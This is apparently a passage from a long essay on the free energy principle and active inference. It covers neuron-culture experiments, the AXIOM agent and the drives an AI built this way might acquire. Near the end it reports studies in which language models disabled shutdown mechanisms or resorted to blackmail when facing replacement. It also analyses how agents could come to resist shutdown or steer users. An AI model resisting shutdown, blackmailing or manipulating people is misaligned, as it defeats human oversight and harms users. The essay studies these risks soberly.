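Part of the dispute is about what kind of statement the principle is. The philosophers Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright noted that writers have variously called it a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative. Unlike a mathematical result that follows from its premises, a natural law could turn out to be false. In a 2021 paper, the philosopher Mel Andrews separated a model's mathematical structure from its construal, the interpretation that links its symbols to things in the world. On this view the principle is only a mathematical structure, so it is a mistake to demand that it be falsifiable or to treat a fact about the mathematics as a fact about animals. An experiment could refute the claim that "rats explore because they minimize expected free energy," because it adds a construal to the mathematical statement that "an agent that minimizes expected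 free energy seeks information."

### Fitting preferences to any behavior

Suppose a rat in a maze with three arms goes left on 70 percent of trials, straight on 20 percent and right on 10 percent. A modeler can give the rat prior preferences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three arms. If the rat knows where each turn leads, there is nothing to learn, and the expected free energy (G) of each choice is the negative logarithm of the preference: 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 nats. An agent that chooses with probabilities proportional to e^−G then reproduces the rat's percentages exactly.

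The model fits the three percentages perfectly, as it would any other three. If the rat reversed its habits the next week, the modeler could fit the new behavior by reversing the preferences or adding a hidden state such as "tired of the left arm". The modeler can also adjust other parts of the model, so a rat that avoids an arm with food in it could be modeled as having a weak preference for food, expecting a shock there, or having more to learn elsewhere.

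The modeler can make a refutable claim by keeping the preferences fixed and changing something else. If the experimenter blocks the left arm, the model predicts from the same preferences that the rat will go straight twice as often as right, or on 67 percent of trials. If the rat chose the two equally often, this model would be wrong. A correct prediction would support the choice rule but would be little evidence for free energy, because the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the same rule in 1959 as a general account of choice.

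### What the complete class theorem establishes

Proponents sometimes justify this flexibility with the complete class theorem from statistics. *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023) summarizes it as meaning that any system that minimizes a cost under uncertainty can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference. The original theorem, which goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, concerns decision rules, which specify an action for every observation. One rule dominates another if its average cost is no higher in any state of the world and lower in at least one. Under certain mathematical conditions, every undominated rule is either the best choice for some prior belief or a limit of such rules.

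The theorem does exclude some behavior, as the animal in the long grass from the first section shows. The animal hears a rustle 80 percent of the time if there is a snake and 20 percent of the time if there is only wind. If it flees only when it hears a rustle, it makes the wrong choice 20 percent of the time in either state. If it flees only when it hears nothing, it is wrong 80 percent of the time in either state. The first rule therefore dominates the second, and no prior belief would make the second rule best. A third rule is to always flee, which means the animal is never bitten but often runs needlessly. No other rule dominates this one, and it would suit an animal that was almost certain there was a snake.

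The theorem guarantees that some Bayesian description exists, but many descriptions can fit the same behavior. An animal that gives snakes a prior probability of 0.1 and treats a bite as nine times as bad as a needless escape will flee at a rustle and stay put in silence. An animal that gives snakes a prior probability of 0.5 and treats the two errors as equally bad will do the same, so an observer could not tell the two apart by watching when they flee.

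The theorem also takes the costs as given, which matters more for the question of drives. If the animal wanted to meet snakes, the sensible rule would be to flee only in silence, and that rule would also have a Bayesian description. The theorem therefore can't explain why animals avoid being bitten.

It also does not support curiosity for its own sake. In the earlier example of a distant rock whose color is useless to know, looking leaves the agent worse off than not looking, whatever the state of the world, so a rule that includes looking is dominated. A theorist can make looking optimal by writing a cost function that counts information as a benefit, but then the curiosity comes from that cost function.

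Isomura and his coauthors accept that finding a Bayesian description of a system does not validate the free-energy principle. They argue that a description is supported when it predicts data not used to construct it.

### Thermostats and lizards

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained as a physicist, and Roman Leventov have debated whether the free energy principle is useful even if it can't be false. Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls it an unfalsifiable tautology but doesn't consider that alone a defect. Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conserved quantities, is a tautology in the same sense, but a physicist who tried to avoid it would keep rediscovering it while solving ordinary problems. Byrnes says he has yet to find a concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with the free energy principle than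 without it.

Byrnes's main example is a thermostat, which can be described as "predicting" a constant temperature and switching on the heater to make the prediction come true. He asks what would happen if its spring were sticky, if two thermostats had to agree before the heater came on, or if the heater could start only once an hour. An engineer who thinks of it as a feedback system can answer easily, and Byrnes bets that someone thinking in terms of active inference would struggle. He makes the same argument about a lizard that moves between warm and cool places. He finds the lizard easier to understand as a reinforcement learner whose reward depends on whether it feels hot or cold. He also objects that calling a thermostat's behavior "prediction" obscures how it differs from a weather-forecasting computer, which produces a signal now that is meant to match a later one.

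Byrnes also doubts that perception and action could run on one algorithm. After a wrong prediction, the brain can observe what it should have predicted, but after a failed action, it can't observe which action would have worked. It therefore has to learn which actions work by some other method, such as trial and error.

Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, answers that a general framework is useful for comparing systems whose design nobody knows in advance. He argues that control theory works well for machines that engineers designed, but less well for brains and neural networks, which grow or learn their structure. In response to the point about algorithms, he says that perception and action are coupled in one brain, so researchers should study the combined system as well as its parts. He adds that nobody has shown that the lizard's brain contains a reinforcement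 learning algorithm either, and that finding out which algorithm better predicts its behavior is ordinary scientific work.

That last reply is good, but it shifts the argument from the principle to a particular algorithm. Leventov also prefers active inference because it includes reinforcement learning as a special case. This generality can be a disadvantage in a test, because a model that can reproduce everything a simpler one can will fit past behavior at least as well even when the simpler model is right. Researchers therefore have to compare the two on new data or penalize the more general model's extra flexibility.

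Leventov concedes that he finds the usual step from the free energy principle to active inference unconvincing, and he currently prefers to treat active inference as inspired by the principle instead of derived from it. This matters for drives because, on this reading, an agent's preferences and its minimization of expected free energy are starting assumptions that the principle does not have to explain.

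Byrnes suggests checking any claim that the principle implies some behavior by imagining a very simple thing that maintains itself without behaving that way. In reply to a comment that the principle implies that bacteria learn about their environments, he describes an organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings. It would have no use for learning, yet the principle would apply to it as to everything else. Some of the claims under discussion can therefore be refuted without an experiment.

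| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Brains code prediction errors | Stronger responses to more expected stimuli, without signs of the higher precision that could explain them |
| Active inference is the algorithm behind choices | A rival model that predicts new choices better |
| The free energy principle | No observation, according to many proponents |
| A drive follows from minimizing free energy | An agent that minimizes the same quantity and lacks the drive |

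The fasting animal in the first section, whose preferences for being fed and starving were swapped, is a counterexample of the last kind for hunger. Experiments can show whether living things have a drive and whether a particular model describes it well, but they can't settle whether the drive follows mathematically from free-energy minimization.

### Neurons that learned to play Pong

Leventov cites an experiment on living neurons as an example of a result that is hard to understand without the framework. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reports growing cortical cells from mouse embryos and from human stem cells on electrode-covered chips connected to a version of the video game Pong. Each chip received roughly 800,000 mouse cells or a million human ones. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells through the place and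 rate of the pulses. Activity in other areas of the chip moved the paddle up or down.

When the paddle missed the ball, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same tenth-of-a-second burst, and the game continued. The researchers reasoned that if neurons minimize surprise, they should learn to avoid activity that leads to unpredictable input, and so learn to hit the ball.

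"In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world" reports on 399 sessions of simulated Pong, each 20 minutes long, including 101 from nine cultures of mouse neurons and 138 from eleven cultures of human neurons. The controls were chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. Only the cultures that received information had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five, and by then they outperformed every control group. The human cultures had started out worse than the empty chips and the simulated paddle, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. The cultures did not reliably retain what they learned and seemed to start over each session.

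A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss. The researchers also measured the entropy of the neurons' activity as a stand-in for average surprise.

| After a miss | Did rallies get longer during a session? | Entropy of neural activity afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable stimulation, then a random restart | Yes | Rose |
| Silence, then a random restart | No, but later rallies were longer than with no feedback | Rose, to a higher level than after unpredictable stimulation |
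| No interruption; the ball bounced back | No | No clear change |

The cultures clearly needed feedback to learn, but the entropy measurements fit the theory less well. If neurons learned to avoid whatever raised their entropy, they should have learned at least as much from silence as from the unpredictable stimulation. Kagan and colleagues reply that the entropy of the neurons' activity does not exactly match the unpredictability of their input, and that a random restart is unpredictable even after silence. This may be right, but it weakens the case for using entropy as a measure of what drives learning. Because free energy is an upper bound on surprise, a fall in surprise also does not show that free energy has fallen.

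The feedback after hits and misses also differed in pulse rate, number of pulses and duration, as well as predictability. The burst after a hit contained about 10 pulses at 100 per second. The stimulation after a miss contained about 20 pulses at five per second, spread over a period 40 times as long. The researchers note that rapid firing strengthens connections between neurons. The burst after a hit might therefore have stabilized the connections that had just produced it, while the irregular pulses after a miss disrupted the connections that had produced the miss. Kagan and his coauthors offer this mixture of Hebbian plasticity, in which neurons that fire together strengthen their connections, and homeostatic plasticity, which keeps activity within bounds, as a possible mechanism for free-energy minimization, but it could also explain the results on its own.

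Experimenters could separate the two accounts by matching the two kinds of feedback in length and number of pulses, then swapping them so that a hit led to unpredictable input and a miss to predictable input. If the cultures avoid unpredictability, they should learn to miss. Kagan and colleagues call their results supportive but "not conclusive", and say that future work should examine the cultures' behavior with an explicit generative model. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues have since simulated the Pong experiments with active inference. They distinguish reactive behavior from sentient behavior, in which an agent models the consequences of its actions, and from intentional behavior, which is driven by a preferred end point. Their simulation shows that active inference could produce such learning, but doesn't establish that it did so in the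 cultures.

The result is evidence that feedback can usefully shape a culture's activity, and weaker evidence that cultures avoid unpredictable input. It doesn't test the general principle. If the cultures have a drive, it is an aversion to unpredictability, the tendency that would keep an animal in the dark room. The experiment didn't test whether they would seek out information.

### Predicting what a culture will learn

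Isomura's group has instead used cultures that receive input but can't influence it. *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (2015) reported that neurons could learn to separate two signals mixed in their input, and called the results "entirely consistent" with the free energy principle. In *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, Isomura and Friston (2018) then asked whether the neurons' responses matched those of an ideal Bayesian observer. The 2023 experiment went further by using early responses to forecast later ones.

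The cultures contained rat cortical cells on a dish with 64 electrodes. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random, and 32 electrodes delivered pulses that depended on them. Half of these electrodes followed the first source with a probability of 75 percent and the second with 25 percent, and the other half did the reverse. Each session consisted of 256 seconds of stimulation and 244 seconds of rest, and the researchers repeated the same sequence for 100 sessions. Over time, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first source and others mainly to the second. A drug that blocks one kind of receptor needed for plasticity reduced this change.

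The researchers first fitted a simple neural network to the responses. They then worked backward from its equations to a quantity that the network's activity reduces, and showed that this quantity has the same form as variational free energy under a particular generative model. Neural activity then corresponds to beliefs about the two sources, connection strengths to beliefs about how the sources produce the pulses, and firing thresholds to prior beliefs about whether a source is on. The researchers used only the first 10 sessions to predict how the connections would change over the remaining 90.

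In 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4 percent up to the last session. That figure is the squared error relative to the squared size of the connections, so the typical error could be up to 20 percent of their size. The researchers also report predicting more than 80 percent of the neuronal responses in session 100.

They then tested the proposed link between thresholds and prior beliefs. In simulations, the network learned well with a prior probability of 50 percent that each source was on, and badly with 20 or 80 percent. Drugs that made the neurons less or more excitable also impaired their learning, as the simulations had predicted. Lakatos asked for new predictions of this kind. But too little or too much excitability might disrupt learning for many reasons, so the result doesn't show that thresholds encode beliefs.

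*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, calls this work the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform variational Bayesian inference. A successful forecast is better evidence than a model fitted after the fact. But the learning rule behind this forecast combines Hebbian plasticity with a homeostatic adjustment, and the mathematical equivalence means that a neuroscientist could make the same forecast without mentioning free energy. Isomura and colleagues argue that the principle is needed to balance the two kinds of plasticity correctly, since simple Hebbian rules with arbitrary settings fail to separate the signals. To show that free energy predicts learning better than other accounts, researchers would have to compare its forecasts with those of rival plasticity rules fitted to the same 10 sessions. They should also test it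 against a forecast of no further change, because squared errors are small when connections change little.

The experiment therefore supports a specific model of perception and learning, but it does not test the general principle or the derivation of a drive. The cultures' responses had no effect on the pulses they received, so the cultures could not pursue a preferred outcome or seek information.

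### Expected stimuli and the start of a movement

In whole brains, the most direct tests concern predictive coding. In its basic form, an expected stimulus should produce little prediction error and therefore a weak response. Bowman, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Is predictive coding falsifiable?*, discuss cases where the most expected stimulus produces the largest response. A defender can say that the brain gives expected stimuli more precision, which amplifies whatever error remains. This defense could protect the theory from any result, but Bowman and colleagues point out that higher precision should also make the response earlier and faster. If a large response is neither earlier nor faster, the defense fails. Such recordings bear on how the brain codes errors, but they don't show whether any drive comes from minimizing free energy, because a brain could code prediction errors either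 way.

In a review, Hodson, Mehta and Smith (2024) found modest support for predictive coding, but noted that models in which signals only travel forward through the brain could explain some of the positive results. Most of the active inference studies they reviewed fitted a model to behavior to describe differences between people or groups. The models usually fitted well, but few studies were designed to test whether a competing theory would fit better.

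*Prediction in action*, a review of active inference in planning, decision-making and movement, similarly calls the support "fragmentary". It also lists predictions that distinguish active inference from its rivals, including one about how movements start. In active inference, a person raises an arm by predicting the sensations of a raised arm, but the arm's own signals show that it is still at rest. To keep those signals from correcting the prediction, the brain has to reduce their precision. This reduction should come early, be fairly unspecific and be necessary for the movement to start. If people could move normally without it, that would count against this account of movement. It would not count against the account of hunger, since an agent could prefer food and still control its muscles in some other way.

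Proponents continue to emphasize hypotheses of this kind. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (2015) described evidence from the brain's wiring as indirect support for its account of habits and goals. In September 2026, Friston and Parr's *The phantastic organ* presented the history of predictive coding as a framework for producing anatomical and physiological hypotheses. Those hypotheses may well be productive, but most concern how brains interpret their input, and they do not explain why an animal wants what it wants.

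### Separating curiosity from reward and chance

Experiments on human choice come closer to testing a drive. According to "Prediction in action", active inference predicts that people will choose the more informative of two options with equal utility, and that their random exploration will depend on the precision of their beliefs about policies. An experiment has to separate these effects from each other and from the pursuit of reward.

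Suppose a person can press one of two levers. One is unfamiliar, and the other has paid out on 9 of 18 presses, so both seem to pay half the time. As calculated earlier, pressing the unfamiliar lever is worth 0.193 nats of information, and pressing the familiar one is worth 0.024. An active inference agent with a precision of 1 would try the unfamiliar lever 54 percent of the time, and one with a precision of 10 would try it 84 percent of the time. An agent that explored only at random would choose it half the time at any precision.

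If the levers differ in reward, the prediction depends on the person's preferences. Suppose the familiar lever has paid out on 11 of 18 presses, and the person expects it to pay 60 percent of the time. If a payout has a log preference 1 nat above no payout, the familiar lever's advantage is worth 0.1 nats, and the information gained from trying the unfamiliar lever outweighs it. If the difference is 2 nats, the advantage is worth 0.2 nats, and the familiar lever is the better choice. A researcher who chose the strength of the preference after seeing the result could explain either choice.

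The number of choices left helps to separate curiosity from long-term reward-seeking. With only one choice left, a person who cares only about reward gains nothing by learning about an unfamiliar option, whereas an agent that minimizes expected free energy still values the information. In a widely used task that Robert Wilson and colleagues published in 2014, people saw some payouts from two slot machines and then had either one or six free choices. With six choices left, they sought information more and also chose more randomly, so people seem to explore in both ways. But someone who wants information only for the reward it will bring would also seek more of it when more choices remain, so the result doesn't establish a separate drive to know.

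Sam Gijsen and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2022 by reanalyzing four data sets from the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one of two second choices and only this later choice can bring a reward. Active inference described behavior better than the standard reinforcement learning models in two data sets and about equally well in the others. Roughly half the participants were sensitive to information gain. Part of the advantage seemed to come from learning with whole probability distributions instead of single estimates, which a Bayesian reinforcement learner could also do. The study supports active inference as a description of how some people choose, and gives limited support to its information-gain term.

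Even a clear finding that people value useless information would not show that their curiosity comes from free-energy minimization, because a reinforcement learner with a curiosity bonus could make the same choices.

The standard formula values every nat of information about the states in a model equally, which allows a sharper test. Learning which of two friends won a coin toss resolves 0.693 nats of uncertainty, and so does learning which of two strangers won. If neither result affects anything else, the formula gives a person equal reason to learn either one. Most people would presumably rather know about their friends. A modeler could explain the difference by leaving the strangers' toss out of the person's model, or by weighting the two kinds of information differently, as Tinker and colleagues did for touch, voice and vision in their robots. Either change would also have to predict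 some other choice, or it would again be an adjustment that only fits a known result.

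## Which drives an AI built on these principles would acquire

An engineer can build an artificial agent to minimize expected free energy without settling whether animals do. The agent's drives then come from that objective, from whatever else its designers specify, or from the data it learns from. Because someone had to write down each part of an artificial system, its drives are easier to trace to their sources than an animal's.

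### Recent systems

Most active inference agents perform one small task that their designers modeled by hand. AXIOM, which learns simple video games from pixels, is meant to be more general. Researchers at several universities and at VERSES, a company where Friston was chief science officer, presented it in *AXIOM* (2025). They tested it on ten games and gave it 10,000 steps to learn each one.

VERSES also published results in August 2025 for a simulated household robot that tidied a room, prepared groceries and set a table. By the company's own figures, the robot succeeded 67 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the best alternative. VERSES's *Research Summary* describes a related method that builds a three-dimensional picture of a robot's surroundings and tracks how uncertain that picture is.

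On 18 June, VERSES (2026) announced that it would end its AI research and that Friston had resigned. It cited limited capital, market conditions, the state of its products and the time they would need to earn revenue. The decision is therefore only weak evidence about whether active inference agents can work well. Others have continued this work, including de Vries, whose 2026 design for robots with limited power was described earlier.

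### What AXIOM's designers supplied

AXIOM's model of a game has four parts. The first groups pixels into objects, and the second sorts the objects into types by color and shape. The third collects simple motions, such as falling and bouncing, as the game goes on. The fourth learns which motion and which reward tend to follow from an object's position, its nearest neighbor and the player's action. AXIOM fills in these parts as it plays, but its designers made the choices in this table.

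| Part | What the designers chose |
|---|---|
| Preferences | The reward defined by each game |
| Model structure | A world of up to 32 objects, each with a position, velocity, color and shape, moving in short straight-line stretches and interacting with its nearest neighbor |
| Built-in expectations | Among others, a 1 percent chance per frame that an object on the screen disappears |
| Learning | When to add a new motion or rule, and a check every 500 frames for rules that AXIOM can merge |
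| Horizon | 32 steps |
| Search | 512 candidate plans, each simulated three times |
| Information gain | Kept, with a weight of 0.1 |

The planner scores each plan by adding up the following quantity over the 32 steps:

predicted reward + 0.1 × expected information gain

Each step counts for 99 percent of the one before, so a point at the last step counts for 73 percent of a point now. The information is about the learned rules that link situations to motions and rewards, so it is novelty in the sense used earlier. *AXIOM* also gives a formal definition of expected free energy in which information gain has the opposite sign. This is probably a misprint, because the agent's reported behavior fits the scoring rule.

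A reinforcement learning agent with a world model and a curiosity bonus could use the same rule. AXIOM's preference for reward serves the same function as reward in other agents, and the game's designer still decides what earns it. When AXIOM plays a game in which it loses points for missing a ball, it learns to expect a punishment at the bottom of the screen and moves to avoid it. If the designer reversed the sign of the reward, the same agent would learn to let the ball through.

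AXIOM has no internal variables to regulate, and its model contains nothing about the computer it runs on. It may keep its game character out of danger, but it can't represent someone switching off the program, so it has no reason to prevent that.

### What curiosity cost

The researchers compared AXIOM with two deep-learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3, which are among the fastest learners of their kind. They also ran versions of AXIOM without information gain and without merging rules. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs for half the games.

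| Game | AXIOM | Without information gain | Without merging | Better of the two deep-learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −34 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −67 | −37 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | 45 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 48 | 6 |

The results in *AXIOM* show the agent ahead of both rivals in six games, level with the better rival in two, and behind in Cross and Drive, although the text describes the agent as matching or beating both rivals in every game.

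Removing information gain raised the average reward in eight of the ten games, but the increase was larger than the variation between runs only in Cross and Drive. The researchers explain that curiosity led the agent into informative situations that lost it points. The agent gave up reward for information, which is better evidence of a real drive than a visit to a useful cue would be. But someone who wanted only a high score could delete the information-gain term and usually lose nothing.

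The experiment is a weak test of whether curiosity is useful in general. The researchers chose games that a person can learn in minutes and that don't require difficult exploration. They also counted every point lost while exploring, and stopped after 10,000 steps, before the agent could benefit over a longer period from what it had learned.

In the games Gold and Hunt, merging learned rules mattered far more than curiosity. An agent that has lost a point at one spot on the bottom edge can merge that event with similar ones and expect to lose a point anywhere along the edge. The designers built in both this way of generalizing and the division of the world into objects, and they name their hand-built assumptions as the work's main limitation. When they also set the interaction distance between objects by hand, average reward rose in nine of the ten games.

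### Who sets the preferences

Some proponents expect active inference to remove the need for engineered rewards. Wen makes this argument in *The Missing Reward* (2025), in response to David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect future AI systems to learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human writing. Wen objects that people would still have to write a reward function for each goal and keep correcting it as circumstances changed. Wen argues that an agent that minimizes free energy would have an objective of its own.

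The proposal combines two existing technologies. A large language model would supply the world model, since it already contains extensive knowledge of how things behave, and the system would choose actions by their expected free energy. Wen illustrates this with a laboratory assistant that notices a sample turning acidic. It considers measuring the acidity and then neutralizing the sample slowly (expected free energy 0.2), adding a strong base at once (0.6), or asking a person (0.4), and takes the first option because its value is lowest. The numbers are illustrative, because Wen describes a concept and not a working system.

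The assistant is careful because its preferences include avoiding spills and protecting the enzymes in the sample. Wen places these preferences in the C matrix, the list of preferred outcomes described in the first section, and suggests setting them to match what users intend, so people still specify the agent's preferences.

Writing a preference takes as much foresight as writing a penalty. Suppose a fast method has a 95 percent chance of finishing the job and a 30 percent chance of causing a spill, while a careful method has an 85 percent chance of finishing and a 1 percent chance of a spill. The designer gives "finished" a preference of 0.95 and forgets about spills. Ignoring information gain, the expected surprise is 0.20 nats for the fast method and 0.49 for the careful one, so the assistant chooses the fast method. If the designer adds a preference of 0.99 for no spill, the totals become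 1.59 for the fast method and 0.55 for the careful one, so the assistant chooses the careful method. Curiosity would not fix the omission. It might lead the assistant to measure the acidity first, but an agent with no preference about spills could also learn something by watching one.

Wen wants agents to revise their own goals as users and circumstances change. An agent could do this by learning its preferences from experience, but agents that did so on the frozen lake sometimes came to prefer the hole. If people have to check what the agent has learned to want, they are again doing the work Wen hopes to spare them. Wen acknowledges that agents forming their own objectives could end up with the wrong values, and recommends introducing such agents in stages.

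The language model might reduce the work, since it could recognize that "avoid spills" also covers a flask near the edge of a table. But it could interpret a reward written in words equally well, so the reduction would come from the language model and not from the change of objective. Active inference also doesn't remove all tuning in practice, since AXIOM's designers still had to choose a weight for curiosity.

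### Curiosity about people

In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) define intelligence as gathering evidence for a model of the world one senses, and describe curiosity as an "existential imperative" of intelligent systems. On their account, an agent's preferences define what kind of thing it is, and reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent has a precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and hardly any preference among the rest.

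Whether the imperative follows from the free energy principle depends on the disputed derivation of expected free energy. The claim that a capable agent needs the imperative fits poorly with the AXIOM results, because a version without the information term learned most of the games as well as the full version or better. Agents could still need it in harder environments.

Friston and colleagues also expect curiosity to become social, because much of an agent's world consists of other agents, and an agent that wants to resolve uncertainty will want to know about them. They predict that a truly intelligent generative AI would be curious about its users and ask them questions. They also imagine networks of people and machines that share parts of their world models, much as six friends feeling their way around a dark room could quickly agree that there is an elephant in it.

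An agent with an epistemic term would have a reason to ask such questions if its model included people's tastes or intentions as hidden states. Its interest would fade as the answers became predictable, but a wish for company doesn't depend on having more to find out. Khan and Lowe had to give their agent a variable called Socialness and a preference about it to make it become lonely.

Curiosity about people also doesn't include concern for them. A swindler needs to know what a victim believes, and Friston and colleagues warn against outcomes that resemble the relation between predator and prey. They write that maximizing the evidence for a model means making the world as predictable as possible, which sharing beliefs would help to do. But an AI could also make people more predictable by changing their behavior. Suppose an assistant tries to predict which of two films a user will choose.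 With no knowledge of the user, its average surprise is 0.69 nats. If it learns the user's taste and can predict the choice 90 percent of the time, its average surprise falls to 0.33 nats. If it persuades the user to choose the same film every time, its surprise falls to zero.

An assistant that only minimized surprise would rather steer the user than understand them. This is a version of the dark-room problem in which the assistant makes a person predictable instead of seeking out a predictable room. An information term would make the assistant want to learn the user's taste first, but would give it no reason to avoid changing that taste afterward. To give it one, the designer would have to add a preference for the user choosing freely.

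### Machines with something to lose

*Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), by the University of Southern California neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, proposes robots that must keep their internal condition within a safe range. The robots would have soft, easily damaged bodies full of sensors. Man and Damasio hoped that a machine at risk would evaluate events by what they meant for its own survival, and would behave more flexibly as a result.

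Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in 2022 for programs that can't outlive their hardware. Anyone can copy an ordinary program to another computer. A system that learns to exploit the peculiarities of one chip may use far less energy, but its knowledge disappears when the chip fails. Alexander Ororbia and Friston built on this idea in *Mortal Computation* (2023), drawing on thermodynamics, cybernetics and the philosophy of life and death. They use the free energy principle and Markov blankets to describe how such a system would infer, learn and undergo selection, and present the result as a foundation for machines modeled on living things.

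A machine can be mortal without having a drive to survive. A hard disk loses everything when it fails, but has no tendency to protect itself. A fragile body makes damage sensors more useful to a robot, but the designer still has to give the robot a preference for staying intact. Cortical Labs, the company behind the Pong experiment, has sold a computer containing living human neurons since 2025. Its cells can die, but a built-in life-support system keeps them alive, so the culture doesn't have to learn anything to survive.

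Mortal hardware strengthens an agent's instrumental reason to survive because the agent can't be restored from a copy. Suppose an agent expects one unit of value at every step for as long as it runs, and each step counts for 99 percent of the one before, which gives a total of 100. If its operators pause it for ten steps and then restore it from a copy, it loses 9.6 units. If they can't make a copy, it loses all 100 when they switch it off. An agent that plans this way would gain about ten times as much by preventing a shutdown when it can't be copied, even though its designers gave it no preference for survival.

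Selection could also introduce drives that nobody specified. If engineers kept the machines that lasted longest and built the next generation from them, a tendency to avoid damage would spread. If machines could influence which of them the engineers copied, selection would favor those that got themselves copied, even at some risk to themselves, as it favored male spiders that leave their dens to find mates. A tendency to get copied would be the nearest artificial equivalent of a drive to reproduce. Because it would come from the selection procedure, it could appear in machines with any objective.

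### Whether the drives would be felt

A separate question is whether a machine would feel its drives. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. In his view, the brain's most basic predictions are about the state of the body and serve to keep it alive, and emotions and moods are how this regulation feels. The regulation extends down to the chemistry of individual cells, and a program that can run on interchangeable hardware has no equivalent.

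In *Modele AI nie halucynują. Jeśli już, to konfabulują*, an interview with Grzegorz Jasiński for the Polish radio station RMF FM, Seth separates consciousness from intelligence. He says consciousness is about feeling and being, and doesn't necessarily involve being clever or using language. Consciousness and intelligence go together in people but need not do so elsewhere. He thinks fears about conscious AI are natural, but that they reflect how people think about themselves more than what the technology can do.

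If Seth is right, a robot that kept its battery charged by minimizing expected free energy would not feel hungry. A functionalist, who holds that anything with the right organization has a mind, whatever it is made of, could disagree. Seth and the functionalist could still expect the robot to take the same actions, so their dispute matters for how people should treat such a machine but not for predicting whether it will recharge itself.

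Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the activity by which living things maintain themselves, question whether these goals would be the AI's own. In *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argue that giving a robot a body and senses isn't enough for things to matter to it. An organism must keep producing its own parts to exist, so food is good for it whatever an observer thinks. A robot's battery level matters only because an engineer set a target for it. Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the free energy principle, arguing that it describes things that hold on to stable states, while organisms have purposes because they are unstable and must keep rebuilding themselves.

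The difference can affect behavior when a body changes. A caterpillar eats leaves, and the butterfly it becomes drinks nectar, because the same development that rebuilds the body also changes what the animal seeks. If an engineer moved an active inference agent from a battery-powered body to a solar-powered one without changing its preferences, it would keep looking for sockets. The designer could write a rule that updates the preferences, but enactive writers would answer that the new goals still came from outside. They have a point about ownership, although natural selection also shaped the caterpillar's development from outside. Which goals a machine has matters more for predicting its behavior than whether those goals are its own.

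### How language models differ

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude begin their training with something close to surprise minimization. The model gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and training adjusts the model to make the actual next one less surprising on average. At this stage the model can't influence the text it reads, so its training resembles perception without action.

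When the model writes, it draws words from its own predictions and doesn't score plans by expected free energy. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) showed that if a model always looks for the most probable text, the result is bland and often repeats the same phrase in a loop, which is fairly close to staying in the dark room. Developers usually avoid this by having the model choose words partly at random, which makes the text more varied but doesn't give the model a reason to seek information.

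Developers then train the model to produce answers that people or automatic tests rate highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original predictions. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley pointed out in 2022 that this amounts to matching a target distribution, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to:

original probability × e^(reward / strength of the penalty)

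If a polite and a rude answer start out equally likely, the polite one earns 1 point and the rude one 0, and the penalty strength is 0.5, then the target probability of the polite answer is 0.88. The target works much like a prior preference, and training reduces the model's divergence from it, as minimizing the risk term in expected free energy would. The training has no term for expected information gain. A model trained this way may still ask questions or run tests, but it will have learned to do so from examples or because doing so earned reward.

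In 2025, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 and some other language models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism that would have kept them from finishing a set of math problems. Anthropic found the same year that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated companies that planned to replace them. None of these models chose its actions by minimizing expected free energy, so that architecture isn't necessary for self-preserving behavior. The experiments don't establish whether the models valued survival for its own sake, sought it to finish a task, or were repeating patterns from human writing.

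That last possibility matters for Wen's proposal, because a language model could bring humanlike drives into an active inference agent without anyone intending it. Friston and colleagues describe an agent's preferences in terms of how likely it is that "this would happen to me". Human writing is full of characters, including fictional robots, who try to stay alive. Suppose a language model therefore predicts, with probability 0.9, that an agent facing shutdown would resist. If the designers let this forecast also serve as the agent's preference, resisting has a surprise of 0.11 nats and complying has 2.30, so the agent resists.

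Designers can block this route by storing preferences separately from forecasts, as the newer models in the dark-room debate do. They would also have to stop the language model from adding preferences they left out. Wen's proposal expresses preferences in ordinary language, which the language model would have to interpret, and its interpretation could include assumptions about what any agent wants.

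### Each drive and what a designer can do about it

The table sets out what an agent would get from minimizing expected free energy and what its designers would have to add.

| Drive | What the mathematics supplies | What someone must specify | How a designer could omit or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | A reward for expected changes of belief | A model with something left to learn, actions that differ in how much they reveal, and often a weight | Remove the term, lower its weight, or treat a subject as settled |
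| Regulation of internal variables | A way to choose actions that keep a variable near its preferred value | The variables, the sensors, the targets and how strongly the agent prefers them | Leave a variable out of the preferences, or widen its acceptable range |
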